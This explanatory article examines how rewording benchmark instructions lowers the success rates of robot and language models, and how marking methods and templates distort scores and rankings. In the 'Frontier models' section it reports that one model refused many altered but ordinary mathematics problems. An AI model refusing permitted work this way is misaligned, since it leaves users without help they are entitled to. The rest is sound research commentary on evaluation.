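# Drops in task success under paraphrase and what they say about benchmark scores

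## What a success rate measured on one wording tells us

The robot model π0.5 turns on a simulated stove in 100% of attempts when the instruction is "switch on the stove", but in only 2% when it is "switch on the hot plate" (Watts and Cui, *Rephrase Before You Act*, 2026).

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a way of checking the results, that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. The result is usually a success rate, the share of attempts in which the system gives the right answer or completes the task. Most benchmarks give each task in a single phrasing, called the canonical wording. Language benchmarks often also put the same text around every question, such as "Answer with one letter", and this text is called the template. A paraphrase is a different wording with the same meaning and the same correct answer or goal. Users paraphrase constantly, and few of them have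 seen the canonical wording. Yet the headline score, the success rate that a developer or leaderboard publishes, is usually based only on canonical wordings.

### Headline score, deployment figure and inflation

Write S(t, w) for the success rate on task t under wording w. It is a rate even for one task in one wording, because results vary between attempts: a language model picks its words partly at random, and a robot finds the objects in slightly different places. Let c(t) be the canonical wording of task t, and let p(w | t) be the share of users who would phrase the task as w. Those shares make up the user wording distribution. For a benchmark of n tasks:

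Headline score = (1/n) Σₜ S(t, c(t))

Deployment figure = (1/n) Σₜ Σ_w p(w | t) × S(t, w)

Inflation = headline score − deployment figure

The inner sum of the deployment figure is close to what Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) call a question's accessibility in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*. Accessibility is the probability that a model succeeds across wordings with the same meaning while its settings, tools and scoring stay the same. The researchers estimate it by giving every validated paraphrase equal weight, and they acknowledge that these paraphrases only approximate how real users write.

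Here is a two-task example with invented numbers.

| Task | Wording | Share of users | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stove | "turn on the stove" (canonical) | 50% | 100% |
| Stove | "switch on the cooker" | 30% | 60% |
| Stove | "get the burner going" | 20% | 20% |
| Bowl | "put the bowl on the plate" (canonical) | 60% | 90% |
| Bowl | "set the bowl on the dish" | 40% | 50% |

The headline score is 95%, the average of 100% and 90%. Users would see 72% success on the stove task (50 + 18 + 4) and 74% on the bowl task (54 + 20), which average to 73%. The headline score therefore overstates success in deployment by 22 points.

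Most studies report not inflation but the paraphrase gap, which is success on the canonical wording minus average success over the paraphrases. In the example, the paraphrases average 40% for the stove and 50% for the bowl, so the gap is 95 − 45 = 50 points, more than twice the inflation. The gap is larger because half or more of the imaginary users use the canonical wording. On any one task, inflation equals the share of users who word the request differently times the average drop in success they see. That share might be modest for a three-word robot command, but it is probably close to 100% for a long request to a chatbot. The paraphrase gap is then a fair estimate of inflation, provided the study's paraphrases resemble what users write.

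Inflation can be negative, because a clumsy canonical wording can produce a lower success rate than its paraphrases. *The Wording Effect* (2026), which covers eight models and three benchmarks, found that weak models in particular often score higher when tasks are reworded.

The effects of wording need not cancel out over a few hundred questions, as Jo and Wilson (2025) explain in *Position*. They write the result on question i as θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + εᵢ, where θᵢ is the system's capability on that question, s(xᵢ) is the amount by which the phrasing xᵢ raises or lowers the result, and εᵢ is random noise. They assume that s averages zero over all the natural phrasings of a question. Noise aside, the inflation of a benchmark is therefore the average of s over its canonical wordings. If each canonical wording were drawn independently from what people naturally write, that average would shrink towards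 zero as the benchmark grew, and the headline score would be about right even for a system that is very sensitive to wording. But benchmark authors sample only the questions. Each question gets one hand-made phrasing, and the same people or pipeline produce all of them, so the phrasings share habits of style, and adding more questions in that style does not remove the shared effect on the score.

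The formulas above also don't account for differences between users' tasks and those in the benchmark. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) note in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* that averaging over test prompts treats them as a random sample of real use, which they generally are not, and that the distribution of interest depends on the use case. A system therefore has a separate deployment success rate for each population of users.

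There is still a case for using one wording. Jo and Wilson discuss the view that a benchmark is an engineering tool, valuable because it is simple, standard and quick to rerun. One wording may be enough to check whether this week's version of a model beats last week's, but it isn't enough to justify quoting the score as the success rate users can expect.

### What a paraphrase holds fixed

Subtracting one success rate from another makes sense only if every wording describes the same task. In *LIBERO-Para*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier robot benchmarks for mixing paraphrases with edits that change the task. Four kinds of edit cause most of the confusion.

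A typo usually doesn't change what the writer is asking for, so the right answer stays the same, though one wrong letter can turn "now" into "not". A system that fails on "swithc on the stove" has trouble with misspelled text, which is a different weakness from trouble with a correctly spelled paraphrase.

Missing information in a paraphrase is harder to spot. "Pick up the bottle" can replace "pick up the wine bottle" when the table holds one bottle. With two bottles, the instruction no longer has a single right response, so a failure may not be the robot's fault. Watts and Cui discarded phrase sets for this reason.

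When the goal changes, as from "turn on the stove" to "turn off the stove", the correct behaviour changes too, and a robot that carries on as before has failed. Changing the numbers in a mathematics problem likewise changes the correct answer. If a farmer has seven sheep instead of five, the method stays the same, but the arithmetic may be harder. A lower score could then mean that the model had memorised the old answer, or just that the new arithmetic was harder.

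Only a paraphrase keeps the right answer fixed by definition, which lets a researcher attribute the difference between S(t, c(t)) and S(t, w) to wording. The size of an edit doesn't show whether it is a paraphrase. Adding "accredited" to "Is John a teacher?" makes it a different question, while "Go to the stove and turn it on" has the same goal as "turn on the stove" despite its different structure. Some cases are debatable. Kim and colleagues count "The stove is still off" as a paraphrase of "turn on the stove" because a person would normally take it as a request, but a robot that did nothing on hearing it would not have misunderstood the sentence.

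Language models write most of the paraphrases, and other language models check them. When Faghih and colleagues had people annotate 1,072 pairs, the annotators agreed with the automatic check on 97% to 98% of them. That agreement is high, but a small part of a measured gap could still come from rewordings that changed the question.

### Invariance tests and prompt formats

The distinction between edits that should matter and edits that should not came to the testing of language systems from software engineering. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) proposed CheckList, a method of behavioural testing, which examines how a system responds to inputs without looking inside it. In an invariance test, the tester makes a change that should not affect the output and counts how often the output changes. In a directional test, the change has a known effect. For example, adding "You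 are lame." to a tweet about an airline should not make the system rate the writer's mood as more positive. Paraphrases and typos belong in invariance tests when the task is to answer a question, while changed goals and numbers belong in directional tests. Neither test needs a set of correct answers, because both compare a system's outputs with each other.

CheckList found failures that ordinary scores had not revealed. Swapping one place name for another in airline tweets changed the result of Google's commercial sentiment service in 20.8% of cases. Two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, had benchmark accuracies of 91.1% and 91.3% at judging whether two questions were duplicates. But when a question was paired with its own paraphrase, BERT failed to recognise the duplicate 69% of the time and RoBERTa 25%.

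Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* that scores can change even when the wording stays the same. They varied only the template's formatting: the capitalization of labels such as "Passage", the punctuation after them, the spacing and the numbering style for answer options. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they sampled ten plausible formats and subtracted the lowest accuracy from the highest. The median difference was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest they report was 76, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. The effect persisted with larger models, more worked examples in the prompt and instruction tuning.

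Those models are old now. The spread is also a harsher statistic than inflation, since it can only grow as one tries more formats, and it concerns text that a developer normally writes, not the user. The finding about comparisons carries over better. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points under one format, the order had a 14% chance of reversing by at least two points under another.

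### Robot models and the LIBERO benchmark

A vision-language-action model (VLA), such as π0.5, takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers start with a model already trained on large collections of images and text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular use. For a VLA, these examples are demonstrations from the kitchen or workshop where the robot will operate. Kim and colleagues point out that demonstrations take a lot of labour. The sets are therefore often small, and the model can overfit to the exact phrasings in them.

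Researchers usually test VLAs on LIBERO (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), which was originally designed to study robots that learn one task after another. It has 130 simulated tabletop tasks. To make a task, software takes a sentence pattern such as "Open ..." from descriptions of everyday human activity and fills it with objects from the simulator. It then chooses a matching scene and writes the goal as a list of conditions. For "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it", the conditions are that the drawer is open and that the bowl is inside. People steered the simulated arm to produce 50 demonstrations of each task. Three suites have ten tasks each. LIBERO-Spatial varies the location of the target bowl, LIBERO-Object varies the object to fetch, and LIBERO-Goal varies the goal. The other hundred tasks mix these variations.

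This design suits the study of paraphrases well in one respect. Success depends only on the state of the simulator, so rewording the instruction cannot interfere with the scoring, as it can when a program has to read a written answer.

The way researchers use LIBERO is more of a problem. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) formally describes how each test task keeps the instruction, visual surroundings, objects and goal of its training task, with only small shifts in the starting positions. In the notation used here, the fine-tuning data included c(t) for every task t. Jo and Wilson worried that canonical wordings share a style, but in LIBERO they are the exact sentences used in fine-tuning, which is about as far from a random sample of users' phrasings as a test can get. Zhou and colleagues call the resulting scores, above 90% for leading models, inflated, for reasons that include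 object positions as well as language.

In the original LIBERO study, Liu and colleagues replaced the encoded instruction with an encoded label such as "Task 5" and found no statistically significant difference in how well the robot learned a suite of ten long tasks. The policies they tested were much simpler than today's VLAs, but the result is evidence that a robot can do just as well on LIBERO without using the meaning of the words, as long as each task has its own string of text.

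LIBERO's instruction for the stove task is "turn on the stove", so both of Watts and Cui's instructions are paraphrases. The 98-point difference in success rate between them measures how sensitive π0.5 is to wording, not how much its benchmark score is inflated.

### Ability, reliability and rank

People use success rates to support at least three different claims, and a paraphrase gap has different implications for each. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) argues that getting from a benchmark result to a consequential claim usually takes more than one step, and that each step needs its own evidence.

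One claim a success rate can support is that the system has the ability at all, and a drop under paraphrase hardly weakens that claim. π0.5 can turn on the stove, since it does so every time under one wording. Under "hot plate", it fails to link the phrase to the task. By the same reasoning, a failure on the canonical wording does not show that the ability is absent. But success under some wording can also be luck. On a four-option question, a system that guesses afresh under each of five wordings has a 76% chance of being right at least once (1 − 0.75⁵). Success under at least one wording is therefore weak evidence of ability on multiple-choice tests, but strong evidence on tasks where guessing almost never works, such as turning on a stove.

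A gap in success between wordings counts directly against a model's reliability. Faghih and colleagues call a question brittle for a model when the model succeeds on some wordings and fails on others, and a test with only one wording cannot distinguish brittle questions from dependable ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) evaluated 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of rapid capability gains. Even much more accurate models were still brittle when the prompt was rephrased.

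Then there is the claim that one system beats another. For systems A and B, the formulas give:

Headline lead of A = deployment lead of A + (inflation of A − inflation of B)

If the canonical wording inflates two systems' scores equally, their ranking stays the same, however large the inflation. Even a small difference in inflation can reverse the ranking. If A leads by 3 points on the canonical wordings but its score is inflated by 10 points and B's by 5, users will find B better by 2. Giving both systems identical prompts does not prevent this, because a wording that suits one may not suit the other. Faghih and colleagues found that accuracy on the canonical wording and average success over paraphrases ranked more than twenty models in almost the same order. But among pairs whose averages were within 2 points of each other, about half changed places depending on whether a model had to succeed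 on just one of five wordings or on all five. A success rate measured on one wording will distinguish a strong model from a weak one, but it is little help in ranking two models that are nearly tied.

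## How language model scores change when questions are reworded

Most of the evidence on text questions comes from multiple-choice benchmarks, which are easy to run and mark. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on about 53,000 questions from six such benchmarks, using the original wording and five paraphrases of each question. The best known of the six is MMLU, which covers 57 subjects from history to law. ARC-C, OpenBookQA and SciQ test science, RACE tests reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the best of four continuations of a short scene. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the paraphrases. The answer options and their order stayed the same.

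### How far scores fall

Across the six benchmarks, the 34 models average about 59% on the canonical wordings, 54% on the first paraphrase and 54% on the fifth. That implies a paraphrase gap of about 5 points, although the averages may not cover exactly the same questions.

Lunardi and colleagues plot the score drops for individual benchmarks but do not give averages. To count how many models' scores dropped, they built 1,000 versions of each test by randomly picking one of the six wordings of each question. They then compared each model's canonical score with the middle half of its 1,000 scores. On MMLU, the canonical score was above that range for 28 models, inside it for 5 and below it for 1. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

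These counts establish the direction of the effect but are a poor measure of its size. MMLU's test set has about 14,000 questions. Even if the result on a fifth of them were a coin toss that depended on the wording, the middle half of the 1,000 scores would span only about a quarter of a percentage point. So a model could lose less than half a point and still be one of the 28.

Six of the 34 models score about 24%, roughly what guessing would give, so their scores had little room to fall. Their results on each benchmark are also almost identical. A model that always picks the same option number would produce such scores, and no paraphrase would change its answers. Some of the five models that stayed level on MMLU may do this. It would also help explain why, among models with up to 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the less accurate ones gave more consistent answers.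 Among larger models, accuracy and consistency rose together, with a correlation of 0.79.

### Changing the words or the sentence structure

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) changed vocabulary and grammar separately, whereas an ordinary paraphrase changes both. They tested 23 models, ranging from 270 million to 235 billion parameters, on MMLU, SQuAD and AMEGA. In SQuAD, a model finds the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. In AMEGA, it writes free-text answers about 20 medical cases, and an LLM judge (a language model that grades other models' answers) gives up to 50 points per case.

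The researchers changed the vocabulary by giving each whole test item to Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They told it to substitute synonyms that fit the context, keep technical terms, and list every substitution. For SQuAD, they also told it to leave the answer in the passage unchanged.

Changing the grammar took two steps. First, a parser identified the parts of each sentence, such as subject and object, and fixed rules determined which of eight transformations were suitable. These included turning active sentences into passive ones and changing "give him the book" to "give the book to him". Llama then applied one of the suitable transformations, picked at random, to the main clause only.

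| Benchmark | Measure | Average fall with synonyms | Average fall with new sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Share of correct answers | 7.72 points | 1.64 points |
| SQuAD | Word overlap with the reference answer (F1) | 3.38 points | 2.72 points |
| AMEGA | Score out of 50 | 1.25 points | 0.54 points |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on particular words than on sentence structure, but their synonym versions of MMLU items also reword the answer options, while their grammatical versions leave the options alone. In their example, a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct option changes from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", and "Expectancy-value" becomes "Anticipation-benefit". These are names of theories, which Llama was supposed to keep, and a psychology student might not recognise the reworded names either. On SQuAD,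 where Llama could not change the answer, the two kinds of rewording lowered scores by nearly the same amount.

The drops on MMLU are also suspiciously uniform. Eleven models from five developers score above 75% on the original questions, and synonyms lowered each score by 8.3 to 9.7 points. If the drops came from each model's own dependence on familiar words, they would probably vary more, whereas a set of questions whose meaning the synonyms had damaged would hurt all good models about equally. If a damaged question leaves a model guessing among four options, a model that normally gets 80% right loses 55 points on such questions, so damage to about 16% of the questions would be enough for a 9-point drop. Similar training data could also make the models react alike, and Kostić and colleagues report no human check that would show which explanation is right. Still, 7.7 points probably overstates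 the effect of synonyms on questions that keep their meaning.

Larger models lose more on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between model size and the drop in score. This finding also needs careful interpretation, because the smallest models score near or below the level of guessing and cannot fall much. The 270-million-parameter model scores 13.3% on the original questions and gains 0.3 points when words are replaced with synonyms. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models tended to lose less.

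### Rankings move less than scores

Both studies compare rankings with Kendall's τ. If no models tie, τ is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, so the share that swap is (1 − τ)/2. Lunardi and colleagues found τ above 0.9 on all six benchmarks, which means that fewer than 5% of pairs swapped. In Kostić and colleagues' results, the share of pairs that swapped was:

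- on MMLU, 1% with synonyms and 0.5% with new sentence structure
- on SQuAD, 3.5% and 6.5%
- on AMEGA, 5.5% and 6.5%.

MMLU thus combines the largest fall in scores with the most stable ranking, because the stronger models' scores fall by similar amounts. Among the eleven strong models, substituting synonyms can change the gap between two models by at most 1.4 points (9.7 − 8.3), even though every model loses more than 8. A buyer can therefore use scores on the original MMLU questions to choose between two models unless the scores are close, but not to estimate what share of reworded questions a model will get right.

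Scores are closer together on SQuAD, where 19 of the 23 models have F1 scores between 85 and 95, so a model can pass several others by losing a point less than they do. When the sentence structure was changed, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b rose from 14th to 9th place although its score fell. The SQuAD sample also has only 1,000 questions, and a different sample would have changed the order of some closely scored models even without rewording.

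*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that one alteration to the prompts changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. But this counts any change in the ranking, even a swap in just one of the 15 pairs of models, and the alterations include typos and stray quotation marks.

Rankings can also depend on the kind of paraphrase. *FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) asked nine models whether mathematical statements were true. When a paraphrase reversed a comparison, such as "0 ≤ √x" for "√x ≥ 0", Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 16.7% of the time and GPT-4o never did. When a paraphrase replaced a term with its definition, such as "has exactly two positive divisors" for "prime", GPT-4o failed 10% of the time and Sonnet 6%. Some of these groups have only about 25 items, so the exact order of the models is unreliable, but the choice of paraphrases can evidently favour one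 model over another.

### Older and newer benchmarks

If models have memorised benchmark questions, the original wording should help them most on older benchmarks, which have had more time to spread online. Lunardi and colleagues found only weak evidence of this. The correlation between a benchmark's release date and the number of models whose scores fell was −0.33, which is not statistically significant. Their data could hardly have settled the question, because all six benchmarks date from 2017 to 2020, and with six data points a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level.

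Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *SPENCE*, found a clearer pattern in a different task, turning questions into database queries. GPT-5 wrote ten paraphrases of each question, and software ranked them by how far their grammar differed from the original. On Spider, a benchmark from 2018, all six models lost more than 10 points on the most distant paraphrases. On BIRD, from 2023, scores hardly changed, and many rose slightly on the closer paraphrases. Scores on two benchmarks from 2019 also fell on the most distant paraphrases, but little or not at all on the closest.

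This fits the idea that models have memorized the old questions, but the four benchmarks differ in more than age. GPT-5 also had the correct database query when it wrote each paraphrase, so it could have clarified details that the original question left vague. That might explain some of the gains on BIRD.

### Are the paraphrases to blame?

An automatic paraphrase may be less clear than the original question or differ slightly in meaning, and a wrong answer caused by either problem doesn't show a weakness in the model. Some researchers did much more than others to guard against this.

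| Study | Author of the paraphrases | Check on meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Lunardi and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | Statistical comparison of the models' answers; manual checks left to future work |
| Kostić and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | Instructions and grammatical rules; no human check reported |
| Safarzadeh and colleagues | GPT-5 | Automatic similarity filter; in a sample based on 100 questions, people judged over 85% of paraphrases equivalent |
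| Thomas and Thomas | GPT-4o | Algebra software, expert review and a comparison of nine models' errors |

Lunardi and colleagues show that models give more distinct answers to a question as paraphrases are added, that the order of adding them makes no difference, and that average accuracy is the same on the first paraphrase as on the fifth. These checks suggest that no one paraphrase is worse than the others, but they would give the same results if GPT-4o mini had spoiled the same share of questions in every round. One of its instructions was to complete sentence fragments "in a natural way", which is risky for HellaSwag, where the task is to choose how a passage continues.

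Thomas and Thomas tested the objection most directly. They began with theorems that Lean, a proof-checking program, had verified, so the canonical statements were certainly true. They flagged any paraphrase that at least six of the nine models got wrong despite getting the canonical wording right. People also reviewed 15 paraphrases in which GPT-4o had varied phrases such as "if and only if", and found that 7 were false.

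A typical mistake was to reword a one-way implication as an equivalence. If a number divides both a and b, it divides their sum. The paraphrase "a number divides the sum exactly when it divides both" is false, since 2 divides 1 + 1 but does not divide 1. The benchmark counts a model's correct rejection of this paraphrase as a failure. Removing the seven bad items cut the failure rate for this kind of paraphrase from 22% to about 11%.

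Bad paraphrases can affect rankings too. In MathCheck, a benchmark that includes reworded mathematics problems, the same method flagged four paraphrases in 129 groups of questions. Without those four, GPT-4o dropped from second place to fourth among the models tested, because it had given the expected answers to the broken questions.

Rewording still affected results after this cleaning. Of the 43 theorems that all nine models answered correctly in canonical form, DeepSeek V3 failed at least one valid paraphrase for 4.7%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 41.9%. These figures are not average drops in accuracy, because each theorem had about six paraphrases and one failure was enough to count. Average accuracy on the same material was still 87% to 97%. The failures were also repeatable. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each wording, chance variation accounted for only about 2 percentage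 points of Haiku's and Sonnet's flips. If anything, the cleaning may remove too much, because it also discards valid paraphrases that most models fail.

Results from other studies also suggest that the choice of paraphraser matters. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two small models (7 billion parameters each) both wrote and answered the paraphrases, and accuracy on ARC science questions fell by 6 to 10 points. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o to write paraphrases, and none of the six open models they tested lost more than 1.2 points on average. The studies differ in other ways, however, and Romanou and colleagues note that a language model may make questions easier by putting them in more standard language, which could also explain the small drop.

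In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) used GPT-4o to reword 100 MMLU questions. They do not report checking the reworded questions. Six models lost 5.1 points on average, close to what Lunardi and colleagues' averages imply. But Qwen3-235B lost 13.5 points, while GPT-4o, which had done the rewording, gained 8.9. With only 100 questions, a few flawed or unusually clear paraphrases could produce much of that difference.

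### Frontier models

Drops of 5 to 8 points may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026, because the studies tested weaker ones. Lunardi and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini and 33 open models, many of them small. The strongest closed models in Kostić and colleagues' study are GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Current models also usually reason before answering, but Lunardi and colleagues took each model's most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) as its answer, which left no room for reasoning. When they let the models reason step by step, accuracy typically rose by less than 3% and answers became about 7% less consistent, but many of these models could not reason reliably.

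The few results on newer models are mixed. Romanou and colleagues found that the most harmful type of paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points, but lowered GPT-5's by 5.7 points when GPT-5 was set to reason as little as possible. Leang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Magenta*, note that language models working alone do worse when mathematics problems are reworded in ways that leave the answers unchanged. Their own system, which must produce a proof of each answer that Lean accepts and which revises failed attempts, remained robust.

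Reasoning models are also affected by rewording. In Thomas and Thomas's main test, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 failed at least one paraphrase for 18.4% of the theorems it could get right, a higher rate than most of the models without a reasoning mode. But on a harder set of theorems, R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, another reasoning model, were the most stable of the nine models.

Frontier models seem to handle text changes other than paraphrase much better than smaller open models do. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 structural alterations to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 53% for Nemotron-7B and 47% for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52%, mainly because it refused to answer many of the altered problems. Those refusals would be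 failures in real use, but they are not evidence of poor mathematical reasoning.

Opinion questionnaires have also been used to test the effect of rewording on even newer models, but they can't measure a drop in accuracy because they have no right answers. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), eight models, including Claude Opus 5, answered an 18-item questionnaire in its published form and in paraphrase, ten times each. Their average scores on the questionnaire's scales were almost the same in both versions, with a correlation of 0.99.

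*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark of questions that people find easy, provides the newest accuracy results. It groups the questions into families of four closely related prompts, many with images, which differ more than paraphrases would. The top five models succeed on 96% to 98% of single tries, but on average they get all four prompts in a family right only 85.8% of the time. Most of that drop would be expected even if wording had no effect, because a model with a 97% success rate and independent failures would get all four right 89% of the time (0.97⁴).

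## How the marking of answers creates or hides wording effects

Every language model score in the previous section depends on a program or another model that marks each reply right or wrong. If the marking is less accurate on replies to reworded prompts, it will produce a paraphrase gap even for a model that handles every wording equally well.

For a given set of wordings, let m be the share of replies that are right but that the marking rejects, and f the share that are wrong but that it accepts. The measured score is the true success rate − m + f, so:

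Measured gap = true gap + (m on paraphrases − m on canonical wordings) − (f on paraphrases − f on canonical wordings)

Marking errors that are equally common under all wordings cancel out when scores are compared. But suppose a model is right 80% of the time under every wording, and the marking program rejects right answers in 2% of all replies to canonical wordings and 12% of all replies to paraphrases. The scores are 78% and 68%, and the 10-point gap comes entirely from marking. If the program instead accepts more wrong answers to paraphrases, it hides a real gap.

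### Right answers that the marking misses

A model may answer a multiple-choice question correctly under two wordings but get credit under only one. Under the first wording, it puts the letter B between a pair of answer tags, as the marking program requires. Under the second, it writes "The best choice is B, because metals conduct heat." The program finds no tags and records a zero, although B is the correct answer.

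*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, first used a strict rule of this kind. After a review of the models' replies, it added a softer rule that also accepts a bare letter, a letter followed by text, or a phrase like "Answer is B". Even this might miss "The best choice is B". Loose rules can also pick up an answer the model didn't give. If a program takes whatever letter follows "the answer is", it will read "The answer is a mammal" as option A. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) therefore ran a series of such patterns, had GPT-4o mini read each reply too, and used GPT-4o mini's reading when the two differed.

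Other programs compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the options as the next piece of text, and count the most probable option as its answer, without looking at a written reply. This works if the model is about to write a letter. If the prompt tells it to reply "I have chosen option [choice]", the most probable next word is "I", and the letters share whatever probability is left. The most probable letter at that point may not be the one the model would have gone on to write.

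Some programs compare the probabilities a model assigns to the full text of each option, so the wording of the options affects the score. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) compares a model trained on English documents with one trained on a Spanish translation of them, so the two should have learned the same facts. On ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, the English model led by 5.3 points when the program compared option probabilities. When both models had to write out their answers, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%. The researchers propose rewording every option several ways and scoring each option by its most probable phrasing, which reduced a gap of over 2 points between such matched models to less than 1.

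### Twelve templates and two ways of marking

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested how much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from marking. They ran four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Ministral), plus GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Three of their six benchmarks are multiple-choice (ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and the graduate-level science test GPQA Diamond). The other three ask for free-text answers about stories (NarrativeQA), mathematics problems (MATH) and facts (SimpleQA).

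Each benchmark had 12 templates, based on GPT-4o's paraphrases of the original prompts. The multiple-choice templates differ in their instructions, in whether letters or numbers label the options, and in how they ask for the answer.

The researchers then marked the answers in two ways. The conventional method compared option probabilities on the multiple-choice benchmarks, counted shared words on NarrativeQA and extracted the final answer on MATH. SimpleQA had no conventional method. In the second method, an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and decided whether the reply matched the correct answer.

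On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across the templates fell from 28 percentage points with conventional marking to 0.5 points with the judge. Its scores with conventional marking ranged from 25%, which is what guessing gives on four options, to 90%. Its average score with the judge was 90%, so under the worst template the option probabilities were almost useless for predicting what the model would answer.

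Hua and colleagues also checked whether each pair of templates ranked the models in a similar order. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Benchmark | Models ranked | Average rank correlation, conventional marking | Average rank correlation, LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open models | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA | 4 open models | 0.42 | 0.74 |
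| GPQA Diamond | 4 open models | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | all 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Rankings were steadier with the judge on all three multiple-choice benchmarks, but on GPQA the order of the open models still changed a good deal. The paper's main figure for GPQA with the judge, 0.90, covers all seven models. Adding three generally stronger models makes the ranking steadier because they stay near the top under any template.

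On MATH, the conventional marking program was as stable as the judge. It uses algebra software to recognise equivalent expressions, so good marking does not require a language model. But on NarrativeQA, counting shared words gives "Fifty years" only half credit when the reference answer is "50 years".

Marking may also explain part of the older findings on prompt formats. When the judge marked the answers, the standard deviation for Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 14 points to 2. Sclar and colleagues found their 76-point spread in a larger model of the same generation.

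But the two methods differ in more than marking. Comparing option probabilities gives a model no chance to write anything, while the judge read full replies. Some of the added stability may come from letting the models answer in their own way, as they do in ordinary use.

### Steady averages with changing answers

The human marking in Hua and colleagues' study supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that templates have minimal effect on whether answers are correct. For each benchmark, they took 50 questions and one model's replies under all 12 templates, and three students marked every reply. The verdict was the same under all 12 templates for 73% of questions overall, ranging from 88% on SimpleQA to 52% on GPQA. Random sampling did not cause the differing verdicts on the other 27%, because the models always chose their most probable next token, but inconsistent marking by the students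 may account for a few.

Such flips can occur while the average stays very steady. Gemma 2's verdicts varied on 14% of the ARC questions that the students marked. If 14% of the roughly 1,170 questions in the full test were independent coin tosses under each template, the standard deviation of the overall accuracy would be about half a percentage point (√(0.14 × 0.25 / 1,170) ≈ 0.005), which is what the researchers measured. The average stays steady because gains and losses on different questions cancel, but this doesn't help a user who asks only one question.

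*When Format Changes Meaning* (Kang, Baek and colleagues) also shows that minor formatting changes alter even GPT-4o's predictions. The paper traces the differences to instability in the models' internal representations, which better marking would not remove.

### Rewording a template and rewording a question

Hua and colleagues varied the templates around the questions but not the questions themselves. A new template mostly affects how a model presents its answer, whereas rewording a question can affect whether the model understands it or recalls the relevant fact. Their results therefore don't show that marking causes the drop in scores on reworded questions.

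A model can be sensitive to extra characters around a prompt, such as spaces or quotation marks, without being sensitive to paraphrase, and vice versa. Romanou and colleagues tested both kinds of change on six multiple-choice benchmarks, telling the models to output the answer letter. Extra characters lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by as much as 21.6 points on average, while paraphrased questions did not lower it. Paraphrasing hurt GPT-5 more than any other model, but extra characters lowered its score by only 0.8 points.

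The wording of the question usually matters more for estimating success in deployment, since users word it themselves. Marking could still contribute to the average fall that Lunardi and colleagues' results imply, because they marked answers using next-token probabilities, much like the method that failed on Gemma 2. But they reworded only the questions, so the form of the reply was less likely to change.

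### When the format of a reply matters

Rewording a prompt can disrupt the format of the reply while leaving its content intact. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury (2026) had eight small open models sort 4,000 news items into four categories. The models had to give the category, a supporting quotation and three key phrases in JSON, a text format that programs can read. The researchers wrote one base prompt and three paraphrases of it, all with the same format rules.

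With the base prompt, 98.6% of the replies from Qwen2.5-7B contained readable JSON. With two of the paraphrases, about 31% did, yet the model chose the same category as before for 94% to 95% of the items. In one reply it correctly chose "Sports" but left out the brackets that JSON requires around a list. Llama-3-8B's rate of readable JSON fell from 95% to 15% with one paraphrase and 28% with another. Repeating the base prompt changed little for either model, so chance does not explain the drops. Five of the other models produced readable JSON in at least 84% of replies under every wording.

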